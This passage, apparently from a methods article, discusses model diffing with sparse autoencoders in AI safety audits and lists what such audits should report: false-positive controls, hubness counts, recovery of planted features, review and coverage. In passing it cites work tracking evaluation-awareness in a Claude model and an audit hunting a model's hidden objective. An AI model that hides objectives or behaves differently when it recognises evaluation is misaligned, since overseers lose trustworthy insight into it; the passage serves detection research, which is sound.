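Anthropic used model diffing in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public report on the model's safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that Anthropic used the method to track how behaviour related to recognising evaluations emerged during training. Their brief description doesn't say how the audit linked features or whether anyone checked for hubs. Wu and Che describe a different kind of audit, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, which used behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools to look for a hidden objective. Auditors don't need to match features when they read those of a single SAE.

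The model-diffing studies from 2025 and 2026 evaluate features by decoder lengths, cosines, activations and interventions, but do not appear to report k-occurrences. Methods that don't use nearest-neighbour search don't need these counts, but without them readers can't tell whether hubs affected the results of an audit that does.

### What an audit should report

An audit should state how it linked the features and whether the SAEs shared a seed, starting weights or the order of their training data. Several further numbers would allow a reader to judge its list of new features:

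- **False new features in a control:** the number of "new" features that the same procedure finds between two SAEs trained on the same model
- **Hubness:** the largest k-occurrence and the share of antihubs in each direction, with a list of features above the threshold that share a partner
- **Missed features:** the share of deliberately planted features that the procedure finds
- **Review:** how many features the procedure flagged, how many someone inspected, and how many passed an activation or ablation test on new text
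- **Coverage:** how much of the difference in behaviour the features fail to explain

The control needs the same starting conditions as the audit. If the audit uses SAEs with different seeds, the control must too, because a shared seed would make false new features look rarer than they are. Some planted features should be close to an existing concept, since a feature with no close neighbour would be detected even if hubs made the audit miss others.
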